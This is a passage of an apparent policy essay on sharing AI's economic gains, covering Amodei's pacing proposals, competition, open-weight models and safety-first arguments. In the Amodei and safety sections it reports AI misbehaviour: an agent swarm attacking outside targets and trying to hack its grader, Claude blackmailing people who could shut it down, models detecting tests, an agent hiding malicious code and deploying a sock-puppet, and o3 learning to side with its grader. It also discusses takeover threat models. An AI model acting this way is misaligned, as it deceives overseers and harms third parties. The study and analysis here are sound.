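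In January Amodei also called for private action. He thought companies might one day keep paying employees whose work no longer had economic value, and that the wealthy had a duty to give. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. But he said a problem of this size would ultimately require government intervention, and he favoured progressive taxes, either on everyone or aimed at AI companies. He warned billionaires that they would get a bad tax "designed by a mob" if they did not support a well-designed one.

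Amodei considers some of these measures more necessary than others. He says the law should require safety testing, and calls meaningful checks on both companies and governments essential. In January he described his economic proposals, including taxation, as "ways to buy time" until AI could do everything. He hoped that AI itself would by then help people reorganise markets to work for everyone. In June he was firmer about income support, saying it would probably be necessary if the loss of work was large and permanent. He still thought that purpose and meaning mattered more than money, and that policy could only give society time to work them out.

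None of the economic measures is a condition for releasing a model. Under the June proposal, the government could block a system that helped people build biological weapons, but not one that was safe on all four counts, even if it put millions out of work. The government would have to adapt the tax system afterwards. Amodei has left open how the economy should eventually work. A commenter on *When AI Builds Itself*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that once AI is cheap and effective enough, "our current economic setup will no longer make sense", and that society will need a broader conversation about what should replace it. Like OpenAI in 2023, he postpones the hardest question about distribution. He hopes AI will help answer it, but that also depends on alignment, because people would need to trust AI's advice on how to divide the wealth it produces.

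### Why he now wants to slow down

In January, Amodei wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for building it was so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If all democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He allowed for a "slight moderation". Democracies could gain a lead of a few years by denying China advanced chips, and use part of that lead to build AI more carefully.

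By June, Anthropic had become more open to the idea. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked companies to use that option by advancing slowly enough for safety work to keep up and for outsiders to confirm that it had. Amodei did not want them to stop training models.

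Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. By his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

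He also said slowing down had become more useful. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models show many of the faults researchers need to understand. He thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

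Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack explain why slowing down became more urgent, but not why it became more feasible. Amodei's position on feasibility has changed less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still relies on export controls to preserve a lead, though he now also wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China.

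The November essay proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14. Even if each model could build its successor almost instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, compared with about six for a 60-day wait and 26 for a 14-day wait.

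The rule slows progress less than a 90-day pause would, since researchers can continue with the previous model. If the new one would make them 25 per cent faster, going without it for 90 days sets them back about 18 days. If it would double their speed, they lose 45 days. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. They could therefore keep their lead through a few such delays at first, but each delay would use up more of it as models became better at research, unless China slowed down too.

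Anthropic has also postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that this delay is substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. These steps have real costs for Anthropic, but it can reverse them. Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

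Slowing down also delays the benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so he accepts that people may die because treatments come later. He still favours waiting because he judges that a serious accident would do far more harm.

### Would the rules protect Anthropic?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking *regulatory capture*, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting established companies. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, raised this concern in October about a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. Sacks accepted that some of the ideas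 could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds. If a training run of that size costs $20 million and the price of computing halves every two years, it will cost $5 million four years later. Many small firms could then cross a threshold meant for the largest companies. Amodei replies that rules should spare smaller companies. The transparency laws that Anthropic supported in California and New York exempt firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and his November principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A threshold that moved with the frontier would address Sacks's objection better than a fixed number of calculations.

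Even if small firms are exempt, the rules might still favour the company that is already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If all the leading companies slow down equally, the leader keeps its place and continues to earn money from existing products. Amodei himself says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

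But Amodei wants a law that puts outside evaluators inside the companies, rather than leaving Anthropic to set the pace. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. His proposal answers Karpf's worry about self-regulation, provided legislators do not simply adopt Anthropic's draft.

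The law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies want to escape existing law. Her Capitol Forum article, *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), lists their requests for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own and a federal override of state laws. Amodei disagrees with the industry about state laws. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes his view that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Teachout's concern about collusion is harder to dismiss, because Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, and companies that agree to slow down could end up using the agreement to avoid competing.

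Sacks prefers to leave safety to the developers and hold them liable for harm, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Liability works well when a company can pay for the damage it causes, but a company that caused a catastrophe could go bankrupt long before it compensated the victims.

Capture would also affect how widely the gains spread. If safety rules left fewer competitors, the remaining companies could charge more for AI, and more of the benefit would go to their owners. Higher taxes on those companies could recover some of that benefit for the public. But none of the five principles in Amodei's November framework concerns taxes, so Congress could pass its rules, which might raise AI companies' profits, without raising taxes to share those profits.

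### Does he understate the risk of misalignment?

Other critics think Amodei's rules are too weak. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the November framework, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks "very small". In Mowshowitz's view, careful management solves most problems with today's systems but may not be enough for systems far more capable than people. He also doubts Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices. He argues that staying near the front also pushes rivals to build superintelligence faster.

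The disagreement goes back to the January essay. Pessimists argue that training an AI to achieve many different goals will teach it to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei replied that this argument is plausible but unproven, and that it rests on a hidden and mistaken assumption that AI systems pursue a single narrow goal. In his experience, models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text, and later training selects among them. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, another LessWrong post, answers that this supposed assumption is a carefully argued conclusion about what much more capable systems will be like. If so, evidence about current models' personalities does not refute it.

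Amodei thinks there is a real risk that misaligned AI will cause disaster, though he does not think first principles show this to be inevitable or even probable. He reports that in one laboratory test, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. He adds that models can recognise when researchers are testing them, which makes good results less reassuring. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

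The Hugging Face attack makes Amodei's January reply less convincing. He had argued that real models were messier and less single-minded than the pessimists' theory assumed, but in September he compared the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective". The attack shows that a group of agents can pursue a goal relentlessly and harmfully without anyone asking them to, though one incident cannot show that more capable systems will usually seek power. Amodei responded by asking for more time to study the problem.

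## The view that cheap, widely used AI spreads most of the gains

Altman and Amodei both expect that governments may have to support people's incomes if AI replaces a lot of work. A more optimistic view is that competition will spread most of the gains. In this view, rivals copy a successful product, its price falls towards what it costs to supply, and its users keep most of its value. Governments mainly need to keep markets open, and nobody has to agree on a fair division or pass a new tax. Among the heads of large AI developers, Mark Zuckerberg comes closest to this view. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Elon Musk promise similar abundance but give governments a larger role in sharing it.

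### How competition passes gains to users

Suppose a firm pays $100 for a piece of bookkeeping, and a developer builds an AI system that does it at a cost of $10. The developer can charge $95 at first, keeping $85 while the firm saves $5. A rival then builds a similar system and charges $60, so the first developer has to cut its price. If enough rivals follow, the price falls to a little over $10 and the firm keeps nearly all of the $90 saving. If the firm also has competitors, it must lower its own prices, which passes the gain on to the public.

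According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 2.2 per cent of the total surplus from innovation in American business outside farming since the Second World War. They captured about 7 per cent at first, and then their share declined.

In a simple model, innovators who start with a share *a* of the surplus, lose a fraction *d* of that share each year, and discount future money at a rate *r* keep *a* × *r*/(*r* + *d*) of the total value. A starting share of 7 per cent, a yearly loss of 20 per cent and a discount rate of 9 per cent give 2.2 per cent. If rivals caught up more slowly, so that the yearly loss was 5 per cent, innovators would keep 4.5 per cent. If they also started with half of the surplus, they would keep 32 per cent.

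At Nordhaus's rate, the owner in the ten-person economy would keep only 2.2 of the extra 100 as profit. If all ten people shared the rest equally as customers, the other nine would each have about 19.8 and the owner about 22, which is close to an equal split.

But Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century, and AI might not follow it. In Amodei's example, where AI companies charge a fifth of the human cost, they could keep up to 20 per cent of the saving, about nine times Nordhaus's figure. Investors have overestimated the share that companies would keep before. Between 1995 and 2000, the value of internet-era companies rose by about $6 trillion, which Nordhaus calculated would have been justified if they could keep 90 per cent of the gains they created. Innovators had historically kept far less.

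### What users gain so far

Because most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, sales figures miss much of their value. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user in March 2026 would have wanted $124.50 to do so. For about 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year in *consumer surplus*, the benefit people get beyond what they pay.

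Consumers worldwide spent only about $14.2 billion on the leading companies' generative AI in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by two of the same economists that American users gained $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the yearly gain had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The average user valued AI slightly less than in March, but there were more users.

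These estimates support the optimists' main claim that users gain much more than sellers earn. The comparison with 2025 spending is rough because it leaves out sales to businesses. Investors are also paying for some of the benefit users now get, and companies may raise prices when they need to make a profit.

The gains are also very uneven. The median user would have accepted about $11 for the month, or less than $140 a year, while 12 per cent of those surveyed refused even $500. Judged by the median user, chatbots have brought a fairly small gain so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that how often people used AI mattered most to how much they valued it. Income had only a weak link, so the unevenness isn't mainly a gap between rich and poor.

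The survey question also assumes that everyone else keeps their AI. A student might want $200 to give up a chatbot while classmates keep theirs, but be happy to give it up if the whole class did too. The estimates do not subtract the losses of people whose work AI replaces, and they measure consumer surplus, which is not money people can spend on needs such as rent.

### A billion users

AI has spread quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven. In October, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*). Many people are counted in both figures, since the Americans whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed used an average of 2.6 AI products each.

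Someone who asks one question a week adds as much to a user count as a programmer who runs several agents all day. Only about a quarter of the surveyed users had a paid subscription, which usually buys stronger models or more use. User counts also don't show who profits, or whether people who use AI earn more.

Evidence on earnings is mixed. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes a study of 5,172 customer-support workers who resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour with AI, with the least experienced improving most. Their employer could respond by raising pay, or by cutting staff and keeping the savings. Another study he cites found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI text and image generators lost both work and earnings. Their clients could get similar work more cheaply, so customers benefited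 as the optimists expect, but at the freelancers' expense. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs by March 2026 that AI was raising productivity across the US economy, which would leave more to share but does not show that workers are getting it.

### What the developers promise

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects "radical abundance" after a turbulent transition (Lichtenberg, 2026), but he does not claim that markets will spread it. In an August 2025 interview quoted by PC Gamer, he said people would have to make sure the gains were distributed fairly, but called that "more of a political question". At Davos in January 2026, according to a summary by Stellar Moments, he thought distribution "may be easier to solve" than the loss of meaning in people's lives. In a July 2026 essay quoted by Reece (2026), he was still asking what new economic models would help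 everyone thrive once scarcity ended. He is more definite about safety, fearing a "race to the bottom" among AI laboratories and wanting "smart regulation" that can keep pace (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

Zuckerberg relies much more on individuals using their own AI to spread the gains. In his 2025 essay for Meta, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the benefits should be "shared with the world as broadly as possible" and listed rigorous safety work and massive infrastructure as requirements.

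In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg argues that developers' innovations are "quickly copied and absorbed within months", and that computing power will always be finite, so using it for one thing means giving up another. If an hour in a data centre could earn $1,000 by designing drugs or save $200 by doing accounts, its owner would choose the drugs and keep paying accountants. Zuckerberg therefore expects more employment over time. But this argument is in tension with his promise of cheap AI for everyone, because if computing power becomes plentiful enough, there will be enough to do the accounts as well.

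He also asks for a lot from governments, including faster construction of power stations and data centres, continued export controls on chips, and fewer restrictions on training data. He wants to protect *distillation*, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, because it helps them copy each other. These political conditions concern how quickly American companies can build AI, not how people divide the income from it.

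*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), by the chief executive of Microsoft AI, promises "a perfect and cheap AI companion" for everyone who wants one, along with expert medical diagnosis and plentiful clean energy. *Humanist superintelligence* is Suleyman's term for very capable AI that stays under human control and mostly specialises in particular fields. He wants developers to avoid harm before they accelerate, which he says will take coordination between companies and governments because less safe systems may develop faster. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would accept less capable AI to keep humans in control.

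Suleyman expects growth to increase wealth broadly, but does not explain how people without much income would share in it. His best example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20 per cent for the best doctors. Software like this could bring expert diagnosis to places with few specialists, although patients would still have to pay for treatment.

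Musk makes the largest promise. At Davos in January 2026 he called AI and robotics "the path to abundance for all" (Fortune, 2026). In April he proposed a "universal high income" paid by federal cheques, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*, so his version of abundance depends on a very large government programme as well as robots. By December he was calling it "universal epic income" and expecting it within 5 to 10 years, but Gioino (2026), in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income*, notes that he hasn't explained how to pay for it. Competition would make it harder to fund by shrinking the profits that governments could tax.

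Musk says the cheques would not cause inflation because output would grow faster than the money supply. This can work arithmetically, since average prices fall by about 8 per cent if spending rises by 10 per cent and output by 20 per cent. Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, accepts that this is possible but calls the prediction "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". Prices could rise if the cheques go out before robots have increased output.

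When an interviewer asked where ordinary people would get their buying power, Musk replied that they could rent robots and keep whatever the robots earned above the rental cost. He imagined a driver running 20 self-driving cars. If each car earned $100 a day and cost $60 to rent, the driver would make $800 a day. But other people could rent cars too, and competition would push fares down until each car earned little more than $60. Passengers would benefit from cheaper rides, but the driver would lose nearly all of the $800.

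Musk makes a better point when he says that he, the world's richest person, can't buy a better phone than other people can. Designing a phone is expensive but making another copy is fairly cheap, so companies do best by selling the same model to millions. AI software fits this pattern even better.

### The case for open-weight models

Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that Zuckerberg's plan does not give people control over AI, because a giant platform would supply their AI agents. Open-weight models are the best answer to this objection. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, change it and run it. The developer can't later raise its price or take it away.

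Open models also limit what other companies can charge. If any cloud provider can run a free model for $2 a task, the owner of a slightly better closed model might charge $3, but would struggle to charge $20. Marciniak notes that the gap between leading closed and open-weight models narrowed considerably on several tests in 2024.

In 2024, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would stop a few companies from holding all the power, as Fortune (2025) recalled. In 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In August 2026 Meta said it was releasing the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and would soon release a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). These changes expose a weakness in the argument, because people can keep an open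 model permanently but depend on developers to keep publishing new ones.

Nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to help criminals, either. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, so they can get more out of the same model. He also points out that companies used open models to fix weaknesses after the Hugging Face attack. His argument is reasonable when applied to cybersecurity, where one repair can protect millions of machines. It is weaker for biological weapons, and Zuckerberg himself says there is little history to show how large that risk is.

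### Where competition could fall short

Even a free model needs expensive machines. When those machines are scarce, the price of using them depends on what the highest bidders will pay rather than on cost. Zuckerberg says Meta's planned auction will direct computing power to "whatever people collectively find most valuable", but an auction measures value in money. If a hedge fund bids $50 for an hour of computing and a nurse studying for an exam bids $2, the fund wins, however much the nurse needs the hour. The nurse could still use Meta's free version, within whatever limits Meta sets.

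Defenders can reply that high prices encourage companies to build more data centres and use each chip more efficiently. High prices have had similar effects in many industries, though these take time, and the same few companies may own the new capacity.

AI development also favours large firms. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) explains in *AI and the Economy* that a model costs a lot to develop but little to supply to each additional user. If training costs $10 billion, a company with a billion customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million customers has to recover $1,000. Smaller rivals may therefore drop out before prices get close to cost. Marciniak adds that companies that own cloud services can reserve scarce chips for themselves while renting computing power to the start-ups they compete with.

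Even a few companies can compete fiercely if customers can switch easily, and for now it seems customers can. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, which suggests that many people could replace one with another. Switching may become harder once a personal agent holds years of information about someone's health, finances and family. Governments could require companies to let people take that information to a rival, but sharing the gains would then depend on another political decision.

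Copying may also come too late to spread the gains, because a company with the best model could use a short lead to patent new drugs or win customers who then stay. Zuckerberg says even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rapid copying makes leads unimportant. Leads will last longer if developers restrict their strongest models for safety reasons, as Altman says OpenAI sometimes might.

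Zuckerberg himself describes the greatest danger to the mechanism. He writes that a self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of electricity. A laboratory with 2 per cent of the world's computing power would then have the equivalent of 200 units of computing power, against 98 for everyone else combined. He hopes that several laboratories will reach this stage together, and wants companies to build enough data centres to keep most AI working on people's own goals. Competition alone doesn't guarantee either outcome, and he writes that any laboratory that spends too little on self-improvement will fall behind.

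Finally, AI cannot make everything cheap. Pratyush Rai, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Fox Business, objected to Musk's proposal, arguing that people with high incomes would all compete for the same houses, land and schools. Suppose a household spends 30 per cent of its budget on the land under its home, and AI cuts the price of everything else by 90 per cent. Its cost of living falls by 63 per cent. If other people spend their savings on bidding for land and its price doubles, the household's cost of living falls by only 33 per cent, so it loses almost half of the gain.

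Data centres can make this worse. Marciniak cites a London Assembly report on West London, where data centres helped use up the local electricity grid's capacity. From 2022, some housing developers there were told they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

Defenders can answer that robots would make buildings cheaper and taller, and that better transport would let people live further from city centres. These changes could greatly increase the supply of good homes, if planning rules allowed it. But they would not create more land in the most popular places, where rising prices would benefit owners and increase tenants' rents.

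## The view that no gains can be shared until safety is shown

The case for cheap AI assumes that people will still control the systems they use. In his 2025 essay, Altman put alignment before wide access, but treated both as steps in a single plan. Some researchers and campaigners are stricter. They think nobody should build superintelligence until there is good evidence that it will be safe, and that plans for dividing its gains mean little before then.

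### Why safety would outrank the other conditions

If a superintelligence pursued goals that nobody intended, people might be unable to stop it. They would then have income, property or the use of AI only for as long as the system allowed. They also could not correct the mistake, whereas a government that taxes AI companies too lightly can raise the tax a few years later, unless the companies have become strong enough to prevent it.

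Christiano gave this warning in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He takes an AI takeover to mean that AI systems "call the shots", and that a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his estimate that the risk within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. These estimates are consistent, since a risk of 20 per cent a year compounds to 49 per cent over three years, but they are one expert's judgement.

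Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, and that any survivors would lose their self-determination. A takeover would therefore end people's say over AI, while their income and access would depend on what the AI systems did next.

How much this weakens plans for distribution depends on the size of the risk. Suppose AI could double output in the ten-person economy, but has a probability *p* of taking over and leaving everyone with nothing. Someone who earns 10 now, and would earn *x* if AI didn't take over, gains on average only if *p* is below 1 − 10/*x*.

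| Who gets the extra 100 | Highest risk worth taking for the other nine | Highest risk worth taking for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | 0% | 91% |
| Everyone equally | 50% | 50% |
| A minimum of 15 first, then the owner | 33% | 85% |

Real people should accept much less risk than this, because a takeover could also cost them their lives. But an owner who expects to keep everything has a reason to take risks that the other nine should refuse. A plan for sharing the gains therefore affects who wants to take the risk, even before anyone knows whether the AI is safe. At a 10 per cent risk of disaster, a promise of 20 is still worth 18 on average, and it becomes worthless only when disaster is nearly certain.

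In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the AI will pursue once it has new options. They compare this to human evolution, in which our ancestors came to like sugar because it supplied energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none. A superintelligence whose goals had drifted in a similar way would have its own uses for the energy and materials people need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could not learn from failure here, as they usually do, because nobody would survive the first serious one.

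The argument gives better reason to believe that the danger exists than that it is nearly certain. Training can produce goals that developers did not intend, but these may not always differ enough from the intended goals to be fatal, and work on weaker systems may show how to reduce the differences. Christiano also takes the danger seriously but puts the odds of a takeover closer to even.

### Two conditions for lifting a ban

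The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, proposes a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement has at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected through the same petition.

The organisers also commissioned a poll. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. This support may be less firm than it appears, because few people would object to requiring a dangerous technology to be safe, and respondents were not asked to weigh that requirement against slower medical progress.

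The proposed ban is stricter than OpenAI's deployment rule of November 2025, because it would also cover harm during training and testing.

Public support is a separate condition from scientific consensus. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would reliably obey its owner, the other nine people in the ten-person economy could refuse to let the owner build it until they had a binding promise of income. The statement does not mention income or ownership, but its second condition would give the public bargaining power before the technology existed.

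Another campaign, Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats both conditions in a longer declaration, *Say No To Reckless AI*. It also says that powerful systems must have an off-switch and that developers must not build AI that can improve itself autonomously. The rule against autonomous self-improvement conflicts with the hope, which Christiano described to Patel, that rapidly self-improving AI systems will work out how to align themselves.

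### Whether early access makes the world safer

OpenAI has argued since 2023 that wide access helps make AI safe. In a plan published that year and reproduced in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI predicted that "democratized access" would lead to better research, decentralised power and more benefits. Altman had shared a draft of the plan with Soares, who later published his comments.

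Soares fully supported sharing the benefits of AGI. He objected to sharing access early because he guessed that the first AGIs would be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He likened equal access to such systems to a nuclear bomb in every household. He thought it critical that everyone have similar access once the most dangerous period was over. Altman left the draft's promise of shared access unchanged.

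Soares also had doubts about sharing governance. He thought the will of all humans should help decide where superintelligence takes the world, but he did not trust a committee to avert a catastrophe quickly, and he did not want an AGI simply to impose whichever form of government won a worldwide vote.

He and OpenAI disagree about whether the rest of the world could contain a single failure. Suppose each group with a powerful system has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of it. If one escaped system can overpower everyone, the yearly chance of disaster is about 10 per cent with ten groups and 63 per cent with 100. But if the other systems can contain the one that escapes, extra groups make the world safer, as OpenAI says.

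Today's models seem closer to the second case, since even the attack on Hugging Face did little damage. Soares was writing about more capable systems, and his argument does not require anyone to withhold ordinary chatbots. But it is hard to notice when the world moves from one case to the other. Soares doubted that iterative deployment would help, because experience with systems too weak to overpower anyone may not reveal how a stronger one will act.

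A serious drawback of Soares's position is that somebody has to hold the dangerous system while everyone else waits. He was willing to let a group build defensive technology behind closed doors, ideally under a government, but outsiders would then have to trust that group with enormous power. In the 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky avoid this problem by arguing that nobody should build superintelligence with current methods.

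### What tests of current models have found

Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader, often another program, scores each attempt and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or to get high scores from the grader. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act identically, so developers cannot tell them apart with ordinary tests.

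Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to tell whether a model follows its developers' wishes or its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of one model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. The first copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A model that follows its developers' wishes should break the promise less often in the first copy than in the second, and a model that follows its grader should break it more often. The researchers also tried the general method on models they had deliberately trained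 to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for the other copy. In a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The models also sided increasingly with the grader across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. In a separate experiment, teaching an open-weight model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

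These results make it harder to prove safety by testing, because a model that tries to please its grader may also score well on alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to be least reliable when nobody is supervising it or when the supervisor can no longer affect what happens. The results do not show how often finished products behave this way, because companies add safety training before release.

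Christiano described another failure, from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the person maintaining the code got in its way, the agent tried to hide what it had done. It also created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. One case cannot show how common such behaviour is, but this one involved deceiving a real person.

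Anthropic has nevertheless judged that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

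The review was fairly brief and relied only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The review's reasoning matters more for superintelligence than the rating does, because limited ability stops being reassuring as models improve. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own assessment is that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale."

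METR had much better access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had chosen as an early warning. A developer that intends to stop before superintelligence may therefore not know how close it is.

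### The cost of waiting

Delay also matters because about 62 million people die each year, many from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. It considers only people alive today. If they have about 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend that to about 1,400 years by keeping them as healthy as 20-year-olds, building it would lengthen the average life unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded 97 per cent.

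That figure comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, whereas the statement's signatories want a delay of unknown length. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent today, a one-year delay makes a typical person more likely to live to see the benefits, provided it lowers the risk to below about 19.4 per cent. For someone old or ill, with a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year, the risk would have to fall below about 15.8 per cent. A delay can therefore benefit most people while harming those likely to die soon.

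In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Counting future generations favours far more caution. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he estimated that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because so many people could live afterwards.

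Either way, waiting is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer. Soares wrote in 2023 that if developers stopped improving their models' capabilities, researchers would still have many years of useful alignment work to do. Pachocki doubts that researchers can understand how models generalise without help from stronger AI. If he is right, a long pause might achieve little. The experiments on o3 offer some support for Soares, since researchers were still learning important things from a model that OpenAI had released more than a year earlier.

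People would lose less from a delay if weaker AI could supply many of the same benefits. The statement's signatories accept that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and millions of people already benefit from chatbots. The claim that safety must come before any sharing is therefore too broad if it covers all AI, and is much easier to defend for superintelligence alone.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes several ways to get most of the benefits of superintelligence without building the kind of agent that might take over. Scientists could use AI that has no goals of its own, systems that excel only in some fields, or agents that are fast but only somewhat better than people. These alternatives might do nearly as well as a superintelligence at developing new medicines if laboratory experiments and clinical trials were the main bottleneck. Carlsmith would give up the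 main benefits of superintelligence if safety required it, an outcome he calls "costly non-failure". But he notes that those benefits include expert help in making later AI safe, so giving up superintelligence could also be risky.

### What rivals would do

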